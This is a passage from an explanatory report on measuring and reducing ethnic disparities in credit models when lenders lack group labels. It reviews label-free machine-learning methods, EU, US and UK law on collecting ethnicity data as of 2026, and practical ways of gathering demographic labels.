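Just Train Twice, mentioned earlier, trains a first model only briefly and collects the records it gets wrong in a set E. It then keeps E fixed and trains a second model with extra weight λ on those records:

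minimise λ × (sum of losses in E) + (sum of losses outside E)

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) propose a method in *Just Train Twice* that can protect groups for which a simple pattern fails, such as waterbirds photographed on land. They checked which records the method's first model got wrong. They define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Worst group's share of E | Share of worst group found |
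|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Most records in E come from other groups, but the worst group is much more common there than in the training data as a whole. This higher concentration was enough to close 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over the four datasets. Average accuracy was about four points lower than that of the best method on each dataset.

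Keeping E fixed seems to matter. Worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs was 77.1% when Liu and colleagues updated E after every 10 passes through the data, and 88.6% when they updated it after every 50. Minimising the loss of the worst-off fraction, which involves continually changing targets, reached 75.9%.

The lender would gain little from this method. A first model that predicts repayment for every borrower misclassifies the 2,950 defaulters and no one else, so the second model would become stricter with both groups.

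### Multicalibration over ordinary features

Multicalibration starts from subgroups that ordinary features can describe, such as people under 30 in the South with low incomes. It requires scores to be accurate within every subgroup c on a chosen list:

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, x in c) − s| ≤ α, for every subgroup c and every score s

where S is the predicted probability of repayment and α is the allowed error. A typical procedure searches for a subgroup and a range of scores where predictions and outcomes differ by more than α, shifts those scores by the difference, and repeats until it finds no more. If people under 30 in the South with a score of 80% repay 86% of the time, the procedure raises their scores by six points.

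The subgroups may overlap, and there can be far too many to list by hand. In principle, protecting them doesn't require making predictions less accurate for anyone. Martinez and colleagues point out that if subgroups depend only on the model's inputs, the most accurate prediction for each set of inputs is best for every subgroup.

An ethnic group gets this protection only to the extent that the features identify it. Group B makes up 28% of the borrowers in the South. Suppose that, among those with a score of 90%, 95% of group B and 88% of group A repay. The overall rate is 90%, so the score is accurate for the South but five points too low for group B. If district, age and income don't separate the two groups further, the lender could search every combination of them without finding the error. In the benchmark by Hsu and colleagues, methods without group labels, including multicalibration,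 seldom improved predictive parity.

### Group labels hidden in the validation data

Just Train Twice relies on validation data with group labels. Liu and colleagues used these labels to choose the λ and the length of the first training run that gave the best worst-group accuracy. They then repeated the choice using average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows the effect on worst-group accuracy, including for Learning from Failure, a similar method that trains two models side by side.

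| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | Celebrities, with labels | Celebrities, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off fraction | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without validation labels, all three did worse than ordinary training, which reached 72.6% on the birds and 47.2% on the celebrities. The comparison is slightly unfair because Liu and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for ordinary training.

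Just Train Twice needed only a small number of group-labelled validation examples. With 119 labelled bird photographs instead of about 1,200, its worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, but it fell to 76.0% with about 60. On the celebrity photographs, it reached 82.2% with 993 labels, only about nine of them for blond men, the worst group.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) tests two ways to retrain a network's last layer without balancing the groups. The first balances only the outcomes, so that blond and non-blond people count equally whatever their gender. It needs no group labels, even for choosing settings. The second, selective last-layer finetuning, adjusts the last layer on the records where the finished network disagrees most with a copy saved early in training. It uses group labels only to choose its settings.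 The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | Celebrities | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, outcomes balanced | None | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, outcomes balanced | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Selective finetuning | Choosing settings | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer, groups balanced | Retraining and settings | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

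Selective finetuning still performed well when LaBonte and colleagues chose its settings with only 1% of the group labels, six for photographs of birds and 99 for photographs of celebrities.

The bird result without group labels relied indirectly on group information. The validation photographs used for retraining show each type of bird equally often on land and on water, and whoever built that set had to know the backgrounds. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained on a held-back part of the unbalanced training data, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, against 72.6% for ordinary training. The same approach raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments but lowered it on MultiNLI. These figures come from the best of four ways of splitting the data, so they may be somewhat too high.

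Balancing outcomes helps a group concentrated in the rarer outcome, such as toxic comments that mention an identity. The lender's two groups default equally often, so balancing would affect both in the same way.

### Choosing settings without any group labels

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, also replace the group labels in the validation data. An algorithm splits that data into two parts so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the outcomes differs as much as possible between them, then splits each part by outcome. They choose the settings that give the highest accuracy in whichever of the resulting groups has the lowest accuracy. They retrain the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss records from each outcome.

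Without any group labels, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on the bird dataset and 85.3% on the celebrity dataset. Choosing the settings with true group labels gave about the same results, 89.4% and 84.6%.

The method works only if the model relies on a misleading shortcut. On data with such shortcuts, the minority group's share differed between the two parts by an average of 28.7 points. For toxic comments in CivilComments, it differed by only 0.8 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat that dataset and MultiNLI as outside the method's scope. An organisation without labels would struggle to tell which kind of data it has.

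### Groups that the algorithm chooses

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, drop the aim of finding an existing group. Their algorithm learns how to divide people into K groups and trains a separate model for each. If e_k(h) is the error of model h in group k, h₀ is a single model for everyone and h_k is the model for group k, the objective is

maximise the average over k of [e_k(h₀) − e_k(h_k)] + [average over j of e_k(h_j) − e_k(h_k)]

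The first bracket rewards models that serve their group better than the single model would, and the second rewards those that serve it better than the other groups' models would. If neither difference is negative for any group, no group would do better with the single model or another group's model.

On German credit records, accuracy was 74.2% with two learned groups, 70.7% with a single model and 65.9% with separate models for men and women. Cai and colleagues describe only training and test data, so they may have chosen the settings on the test records, which would make these results look too good.

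The guarantee applies to the learned groups, so members of group B could be spread across both and get worse predictions than the other people in each. Cai and colleagues prove that their method can match a division by the true sensitive attribute if the other features reveal that attribute exactly, but then a lender could also have estimated the group labels accurately.

### The case for doing without labels

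An organisation that holds no group labels cannot leak or misuse them, and the people affected by its decisions don't have to choose between disclosing their ethnicity and losing protection. This matters most where disclosure is dangerous or where few people would answer a question about their ethnicity.

Methods that use group labels also protect only the groups that someone thought to record. A speech recogniser may fail for an accent that nobody recorded, and the groups at risk may change after a model goes into use. In a dataset of car photographs with two misleading shortcuts, only one of them labelled, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% and last-layer retraining reached 79.6%. The label-free method of Ghaznavi and colleagues reached 82.1%. The methods that used labels corrected for the labelled shortcut but missed some of the effect of the other.

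The argument is stronger for intersecting groups, because some of the lender's 12 groups by ethnicity, sex and age would have too few borrowers to train on separately. Cai and colleagues' algorithm divided records of criminal defendants into two groups, one with a much larger share of non-white men under 45 and the other with a larger share of non-white women aged 25 to 45. Dividing the defendants by race alone would not have shown this pattern.

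### Whether anyone can check the result

The main objection is that an organisation without group labels can't tell whether a method has helped the people it was meant to help. If the lender has no labels or proxies, its records are consistent with any approval rate for group B from 0% to 100%. Even the evidence for these methods comes from labelled data. Wang and colleagues note that researchers usually simulate missing labels by deleting known ones, which may not reflect how labels go missing in practice.

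A worst-case guarantee can be too weak to replace the check. The lender can measure the average loss of the worst-off tenth of borrowers in test data without knowing anyone's group, and no group of that size can have a higher average loss. For errors, this limit is the overall error rate divided by 10%, up to a maximum of 100%. If a model is wrong about 1% of borrowers, a group that makes up a tenth of them has an error rate of at most 10%. If it is wrong about 10%, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. The guarantee also does not cover approval rates.

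A more practical response is to collect group labels only for checking. The organisation could then train and decide without them, and ask a limited sample of people instead of everyone. The label counts from the image experiments are too low for this purpose, because ordinary training there left some groups 20 to 50 points behind the average, and gaps that large take fewer labels to detect. The lender would still need labels from about 6,600 randomly chosen people to detect a five-point gap. Equalising approval rates between the North and the South uses no group labels and nearly closes the lender's gap, but the lender would need labels to know that.

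## What the law allows organisations to collect and use

The lender needs group labels to measure its five-point gap in approval rates, but the law may not allow it to ask for them. Collecting people's ethnicity, using it to test or train a model, and using it to decide on someone's loan are separate legal questions, so a lender that is allowed to collect the data may still be restricted in how it uses them. The table roughly outlines the rules for ethnicity in late 2026.

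| Loan | Ask for ethnicity | Test a model | Train a model | Decide about an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, personal loan | With explicit consent, or under Article 4a of the AI Act | Yes, on the same basis | Yes, if strictly necessary to correct bias | Generally no |
| US, personal loan | Only for a self-test, or if an authority requires it | Yes, in a self-test | Uncertain | No |
| US, mortgage | Must ask | Yes | Uncertain | No |
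| UK, personal loan | Yes, to monitor equality | Yes | Probably | Generally no |

### Special category data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans organisations from processing special category data unless an exception applies. Processing means almost anything done with data, including collecting and storing them. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the categories as race and ethnic origin, health, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, sexual orientation and sex life, trade union membership, and political, religious or philosophical views.

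Sex and age are not on the list of specially protected data, so a lender can compare approval rates for men and women, or for younger and older applicants, on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Disability usually counts as health data, which is on the list, so comparing disabled applicants with others requires an exception, as comparing ethnic groups does.

Estimating ethnicity from surnames may not avoid the ban. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can have the same protection as the characteristic itself. The case concerned public declarations that named people's partners, which let readers infer their sexual orientation. A 70% guess at ethnicity based on a surname and a district reveals less, so it is unclear how far the ruling applies. A lender would still be unwise to assume that such estimates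 are exempt.

One exception is explicit consent, which is valid only if people give it freely. This suits a voluntary survey of past applicants, who lose nothing by refusing. Consent is harder to rely on in a loan application, because an applicant may fear that refusing will count against them. A lender that relies on consent also collects group data only from people who agree, which can distort the measured gap between groups.

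### Article 4a of the AI Act

Another exception allows organisations to process special category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the AI Act as Article 4a on 27 July 2026. The GDPR permits legislators to create exceptions for a substantial public interest. In recital 9 of the regulation's preamble, the legislators declare that detecting and correcting bias is such an interest because it protects people from discrimination.

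Article 4a treats providers and deployers of AI systems differently. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, a company that builds a system for its own use is also a provider. The Act classes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. A lender that builds its own scoring model is therefore the provider of a high-risk system and can rely on paragraph 1, but one that buys a model from a supplier is a deployer and has to rely on paragraph 2.

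Both paragraphs impose the same six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access strictly.
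4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The organisation's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data could not have achieved the aim.

These conditions apply on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules. Article 4a does not let the lender force anyone to answer. The article is most useful to an organisation that already holds sensitive data for another purpose, such as a hospital with health records, or to one that wants to estimate group labels.

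A lender that bought its model may label its own applicants and measure the gap, but it would seem to break the ban on sharing if it sent the labels to the supplier for retraining. It could still send aggregate figures, because an approval rate for 2,000 people doesn't reveal anyone's ethnicity. Hiring an outside auditor raises a similar problem if the auditor needs to see individual records.

The duty to delete group labels makes repeated checks harder. A gap between groups can return when the lender changes its model or attracts different applicants. The lender would then need a new labelled sample, unless it had kept its labels because it could show that it was still correcting the original bias.

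Paragraph 1 helps providers of high-risk systems meet a duty set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*. They must examine their data for possible biases and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The 2026 regulation postponed that duty to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, but the legislators let providers use Article 4a immediately so that they could prepare.

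Paragraph 2 covers deployers of high-risk systems, and both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only if strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The legislators were especially concerned about systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. In lending, for example, refused applicants never produce repayment records for the next model. Recital 9 gives another example, tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

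Paragraph 2 creates no duty to test, and the legislators added a sentence to make this explicit. A company that uses an ordinary AI system may therefore use sensitive data to test for bias, or may choose not to test. Other laws against discrimination still apply to its decisions.

Article 4a applies only to AI. If the lender's staff used their own judgement to decide on loans, the lender would need consent or another exception to compare their decisions by ethnicity.

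### How the exception grew

The original AI Act of 2024 had a narrower exception, Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 with the other rules on high-risk systems, but the new regulation deleted it less than a week before that date. According to Recital 9, Article 4a keeps the old limits, conditions and safeguards, so the new exception differs mainly in who can use it and when. For example, Article 10(5) would not have covered a company that deploys a credit model it bought, or the provider of a low-risk recommendation system. Both can now use Article 4a.

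The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, had asked for limits on this expansion in a joint opinion published on 20 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that organisations process sensitive data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, within a clearly defined scope and with robust safeguards.

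The final text largely follows the advice on necessity and safeguards. Its scope is still very wide, because paragraph 2 can apply to any AI system or model whose biases are likely to cause one of the listed harms. Preventing unneeded collection therefore depends largely on how strictly the words "strictly necessary" are applied.

### Showing that group labels are strictly necessary

Article 4a does not specify how thoroughly an organisation must try other data first. The safest course for the lender is to test the alternatives on its own records, write down the results and show that none could answer its question. Its question is whether it approves group B five points less often than group A. The earlier calculations for this lender would give it the following evidence:

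| Alternative | What the lender finds |
|---|---|
| Synthetic records | The gap depends on what the lender assumed when it created them |
| Anonymised census totals by district | The gap could be anywhere from 62 points in group B's favour to 33 points against it |
| Ethnicity estimated from district | 5 points by the probabilistic formula, 41.7 by the linear one |
| True labels for 500 people | A 12% chance of detecting a five-point gap |
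| True labels for 6,620 people | An 80% chance of detecting it |

The lender cannot use synthetic data to find out how ethnicity relates to approval, because it would have to decide that relationship itself when generating artificial applicants and giving each one an ethnicity. It could copy the relationship from real applicants only if it already had their group labels. Synthetic records are still useful for checking that the testing software works before real labels arrive.

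The case against using estimates is weaker. District is a poor proxy, so the lender should also try surnames combined with addresses. Elzayn and colleagues needed only 1,500 true labels alongside their estimates in the voter-data experiment, so a data protection authority could reasonably ask why the lender needs 6,620. The lender would have to show that this method, applied to the lender's data, gives a range too wide to be useful. It could also argue that estimating the ethnicity of 100,000 people without asking them is more intrusive than inviting a few thousand to answer.

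Strict necessity also limits how much the lender collects. If sampling by district and decision lets it detect the gap with 3,970 labels, a simple random sample of 6,620 is hard to defend. The stopping rule from the section on reducing bias would help the lender decide when to stop collecting training labels. In that section's example, 8,000 labels were enough, so the lender could not justify collecting another 8,000.

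Article 4a is poorly suited to setting a separate cut-off for each group. A lender that used a cut-off of 70 for group A and 67 for group B would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, although the article is meant to allow only temporary and exceptional use. The lender would also refuse an applicant from group A who scored 68 and approve one from group B with the same score. An EU directive of 2000 prohibits businesses that provide services to the public from treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin. Member states may allow positive action to make up for disadvantages, but the lender would need a national law that covers its use of separate cut-offs.

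An organisation may be allowed to hold data but not to base certain decisions on them. Sex is not special category data, so insurers, for example, can record it and compare how they treat men and women. But since a Court of Justice ruling took effect in December 2012, they have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums on new contracts because of their sex.

### When US lenders may not ask, and when they must

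In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which has separate sections on collecting and using information. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a loan, with a few exceptions. This ban does not cover age.

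The main exception for a personal lender is the self-test, a voluntary check of the lender's own compliance with ECOA. This exception dates from the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003), a rule that kept the general ban but allowed lenders to ask as part of a self-test. A lender that does so must tell people that they need not answer, that it is asking to monitor its compliance, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate because of their answer or refusal. It must also tell them if it plans to fill in missing answers from their appearance or surnames.

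A survey of past applicants could meet these requirements. The exception may not allow the lender to collect labels for training, because it covers questions asked to test compliance.

Lenders may hesitate to run a self-test because its results could become evidence against them. The CFPB's Regulation B therefore makes the results privileged, which generally keeps regulators and applicants from obtaining them. If a test shows that the lender more likely than not broke the law, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege. The privilege also covers tests that find no violation, but not data collection that the law requires, because that does not count as a voluntary self-test.

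Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex so that authorities can monitor lending. Applicants may decline, in which case the CFPB requires the lender to record the information as far as possible from the applicant's appearance or surname. A bank may therefore have to ask about race when a customer applies for a mortgage but be forbidden to ask when the same customer applies for an ordinary personal loan.

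Some lenders must also collect the ethnicity, race and sex of small-business owners. In May 2026 the CFPB narrowed this duty. Its rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, excludes small loans, merchant cash advances and agricultural loans, and no longer requires lenders to collect prices, reasons for refusal or detailed racial and ethnic categories. Authorities will still be able to compare broad groups, but without prices they can't tell from these data whether approved borrowers from different groups pay the same. A disparity that affects one ethnic community within a broad category will also be harder to find.

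### When using a group label is disparate treatment

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The invented lender's use of home district may be a case of disparate impact.

Setting separate cut-offs by race would reduce that impact but would itself be disparate treatment. If the cut-off were 70 for group A and 67 for the other group, a rejected applicant from group A with a score of 68 could cite the rule as proof that ethnicity decided the case. The lender could not defend itself by showing that the rule made approval rates more equal. A group-blind model avoids this problem but is less accurate, as the section on interventions described.

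Whether a lender may use group labels during training is less clear. The finished model gives the same score to two people with the same features, whatever their race. But the lender would have used race to shape the model, and a court might object to that. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city did not have strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

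A critic could apply the reasoning in *Ricci* to a lender that rejects its most accurate model because of a racial gap. The lender could reply that the firefighters had already taken the exam and lost a result they had earned, while nobody has a claim to a model the lender never used. *Ricci* was also about employment law. Until courts decide a similar case about credit models, a lender is in a stronger legal position if it can also give a business reason for its choice, such as more accurate scores for group B.

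Lenders used to have one clear way to use race in a lending decision, through special purpose credit programmes. ECOA allows these programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and lenders could ask applicants about a characteristic that determined eligibility. In April 2026 the CFPB barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to determine eligibility for these programmes.

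### Federal policy in late 2026

That change was part of a wider retreat from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever possible. A year later, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", Regulation B's version of disparate impact. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

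The CFPB argues that ECOA prohibits discrimination against an applicant but contains no wording about the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court found such wording in the employment and housing laws, but has never decided whether ECOA covers effects. The older regulation relied instead on ECOA's legislative history. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and regulators followed that view for nearly fifty years. Under their guidance, someone could challenge even a neutral factor in a credit-scoring system, such as the invented lender's use of district.

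Opponents have filed two lawsuits against the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that ECOA permits claims based on effects and that the bureau had no authority to abolish them. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. According to the blog, appeals are likely and the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders have to follow the new rule unless a court sets it aside.

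Personal loans, credit cards and car finance are among the products most affected by the change, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Mortgages, by contrast, also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January to remove its regulation on such claims (HUD, 2026), but it cannot overturn the court's reading of the law.

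*FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes similar moves at other agencies. Title VI in the table is the federal ban on racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

| Agency | Law | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Effects test removed in July 2026, with two lawsuits pending |
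| HUD | Fair Housing Act | Proposal of January 2026 to remove the regulation still pending |
| HUD | Title VI | Proposal of August 2026, open for comment until 9 October |
| Department of Justice | Title VI | Disparate-impact provisions removed in December 2025 |

These changes don't let the invented lender treat applicants differently by race, and they leave the ban on asking about race in place. But they weaken its federal reasons for measuring an approval gap and may make correcting one riskier. After *Ricci*, an employer can defend a race-conscious choice with strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. If ECOA creates no such liability, a lender cannot use ECOA for a similar defence. The lender still has some reason to run a self-test, because an approval gap can matter under ECOA as a sign of intentional discrimination.

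### What the states require

State law can still make a lender liable for the effects of a neutral rule. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. New York reminded lenders that its own fair lending law still applies. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that on 17 September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare, and said they would keep enforcing those protections.

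A lender in such a state may therefore be held responsible for a disparity that federal rules discourage it from measuring with true labels. It can run a self-test or estimate people's groups from names and addresses. The CFPB's Regulation B also allows lenders to collect information that a state regulation, or an order from or agreement with a state attorney general, requires for monitoring compliance. A state that wanted better evidence could use this exception to have lenders ask applicants which groups they belong to.

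A lender that operates nationally also has to decide whether to run one model or several. A single model has to comply with the strictest state's law. With separate models, the lender could ignore disparate impact in states whose laws don't prohibit it, but it would then have to explain why similar applicants get different decisions on either side of a state border.

### The United Kingdom

British law has a broader exception for monitoring equality. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets an organisation process data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether it treats groups equally, provided the aim is to promote or maintain equality. The exception covers decisions by people as well as by AI, so a British lender could use such data to audit both its loan officers and its model.

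The organisation must not use the data to make decisions about particular people or in a way that is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and anyone can tell it in writing to stop using their data for this purpose. Testing a model clearly meets these conditions. Training a group-blind model to reduce a gap between groups probably does too, since the aim is to promote equality, but setting an applicant's cut-off by ethnicity does not. The Equality Act 2010 also prohibits direct racial discrimination, even by a lender with good intentions, although it allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups.

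### Data minimisation and the case for testing

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose. This seems to conflict with fairness testing, which requires an organisation to collect sensitive information that it doesn't need for its decisions.

One reason to collect little group-labelled data is the harm it can do. If the labels leak, customers can't change their ethnic origin as they could a password. A lender that holds labels for testing could later use them for marketing, or a government could demand them. Article 4a increases this risk because many organisations can rely on it, and each initially judges whether its own collection is strictly necessary. Since paragraph 2 creates no duty to test, a company could also collect sensitive data in the name of fairness and then do little about the gaps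 it finds.

On the other hand, people harmed by a biased model can rarely discover the bias themselves. A refused loan applicant sees one decision and cannot compare it with thousands of others. If the law bars the lender from holding group labels, the lender can't discover the bias either, and people in group B keep their privacy but continue to lose loans. Recital 9 adopts this argument by describing bias detection as a substantial public interest. A ban on collecting labels also protects organisations that would rather not know about bias, because without labels it is hard to prove that their decisions are unequal.

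Both arguments are right, but they apply to different amounts of data. The privacy risk grows with the number of people labelled and the time the lender keeps the labels, whereas a test needs only a sample. The lender needs labels for at most 7,000 of its 100,000 past applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting its gap. It can also use this calculation as evidence that it has collected no more data than it needs.

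Data minimisation also requires data to be adequate for their purpose, so a sample can be too small to comply. If the lender asks 500 people for their ethnicity, it intrudes on their privacy and takes on the risk of holding 500 sensitive records, yet will probably still fail to detect the gap it is looking for. The lender should either collect enough labels to detect the gap or wait until it can.

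Small groups are the hardest to check. Measuring a five-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of applicants would take labels for about 59,500 randomly chosen people, most of them from the majority. A lender could reduce that number by pooling several years of records or accepting a less precise answer. It could also invite volunteers from the small group through community organisations, but they might differ from other applicants. If none of these options is good enough, the lender must either ask most of its applicants for sensitive information or leave the smallest group without a reliable check.

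## Collecting group labels and keeping them safe

Even where the law lets the lender ask for ethnicity, people can decline to answer. The lender needs labels from about 6,620 randomly chosen applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting its five-point gap. If 60% of people answer, it has to contact about 11,000, and the 4,400 who don't answer may differ from those who do.

### Five ways to obtain labels

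The lender could ask every new applicant, survey a sample of past ones, match its files to public records, pay a panel of volunteers, or have an outside custodian collect and hold the labels. The table uses the invented dollar prices from the section on comparing interventions.

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Who goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for every new applicant | About $1 an answer | Future applicants who agree to answer | Past applicants, and people who distrust the lender |
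| Survey of a sample | About $5 an answer | Past applicants the lender can reach and persuade | People who have moved, or who resent a refusal |
| Matching to public records | Low for each person | Places whose records list the attribute | Anyone not in the records |
| Paid panel | A few dollars a person | Panel members only | Older people and those with less education |
| Outside custodian | A survey plus the custodian's fee | Depends on how the custodian collects labels | People who distrust the custodian |

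Asking everyone for group labels is easiest for an organisation that needs them anyway. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who worked on fairness or on the rules for sensitive data at 26 organisations. Hospitals had demographic data because they used it in treatment, and US employers had it because of government reporting forms. Almost every company that collected its own data had data on people's gender and age, but few outside healthcare, employment and parts of finance had data on their race.

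Auditors of advertising often match people to voter files because the files are cheap and easy to get. However, Imana and colleagues note that only a few US states record race in them. The files also leave out non-citizens and anyone else who isn't registered to vote.

Paid panels have gaps in coverage too. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, paid 833 European job seekers €2 each for a ten-minute survey. The first people they recruited were mostly white, so they recruited another 300 who were not white. In the final sample, 74% had a university-level education and fewer than 1% were 65 or older. Panel members also haven't applied to the lender for a loan, so running its model on their details would not measure the gap among its real applicants.

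People who would not tell a lender their ethnicity may be willing to tell a custodian. In the EU, a lender that relies on Article 4a of the AI Act is not allowed to pass group labels to anyone else, so the custodian would probably have to collect them directly, with people's consent.

### Collection at LinkedIn, Meta, Apple and Airbnb

LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey in which US members can state their race or ethnicity. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey covers about 6% of US members. The same coverage would give the lender 6,000 labels, nearly as many as its audit needs, but they would come only from applicants who chose to answer.

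Osoba and colleagues at LinkedIn tried to correct for this by giving more weight to responses from the kinds of members who seldom answer. The corrected results showed which group was worse off but did not reliably show by how much, and the team would have had to recalibrate the correction for every system it tested. LinkedIn now combines the survey answers with estimates based on surname and address.

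Meta has also asked users which group they belong to, but it relies on estimates to correct its advertising. After a settlement with the US Department of Justice in 2022, it built a system that estimates the racial make-up of the people who see an advert and adjusts who sees it next. Meta introduced the system for housing adverts in January 2023 and for job and credit adverts later that year. Apple has analysed demographic data on users' own devices, which avoids collecting the labels in one place.

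To check whether guests of different races are equally likely to have their bookings accepted, Airbnb has people judge each guest's perceived race from their name and photograph. Perceived race may be more useful here than a guest's own answer, because a host who discriminates reacts to what the host sees. The lender's model doesn't use photographs, so the lender has no such reason to prefer a guess over the applicant's own answer. Airbnb also uses an outside organisation for part of the calculation, and groups records so that each one looks the same as several others.

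### When refused applicants are less likely to answer

If people's willingness to answer depends only on their group, the measured gap in approval rates is still correct. It becomes wrong when willingness also depends on the decision, in a way that differs between groups.

Suppose 60% of group A answer the lender's survey, whether or not they got a loan. In group B, 60% of approved applicants answer, but refused applicants respond at a different rate. If p is group B's true approval rate, and r₁ and r₀ are the response rates of its approved and refused applicants, the approval rate among those who answer is

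p × r₁ / (p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀)

| Refused applicants in group B who answer | Group B's measured approval rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22.2% | 7.8 points |
| 60% | 25.0% | 5.0 points |
| 55% | 26.7% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 28.6% | 1.4 points |
| 47% | about 30% | about 0 |
| 40% | 33.3% | −3.3 points |

A difference of 13 percentage points in willingness to answer is therefore enough to hide the gap completely, and a larger difference makes group B seem better off than group A. If 40% of refused applicants in each group answered, the measured gap would be 5.8 points, close to the truth.

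The lender would struggle to notice the problem. It knows the decision for everyone it contacted, so it can compare the response rates of approved and refused applicants. In the last row of the table, these rates are close, at 60% and 58%, because most people in both categories belong to group A. If the lender weighted the answers to correct for that difference, the measured gap would still be −3.3 points.

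One remedy, where the law allows it, is to ask for ethnicity before deciding on the loan, so that a refusal can't affect who answers, though people who expect to be refused may still be less willing to answer. Another is to follow up a random fifth of the 4,400 people who didn't answer, by telephone or with a larger payment, and count each answer five times. This works only if nearly all of those 880 people answer.

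### Why organisations seldom ask

Almost everyone Andrus and colleagues interviewed described access to demographic data as a serious obstacle. One participant in finance said very few customers answered optional surveys, so the company used the answers only to check its estimates. Distrust was the most common explanation for low response rates. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the users worried about what the company would then stop showing them.

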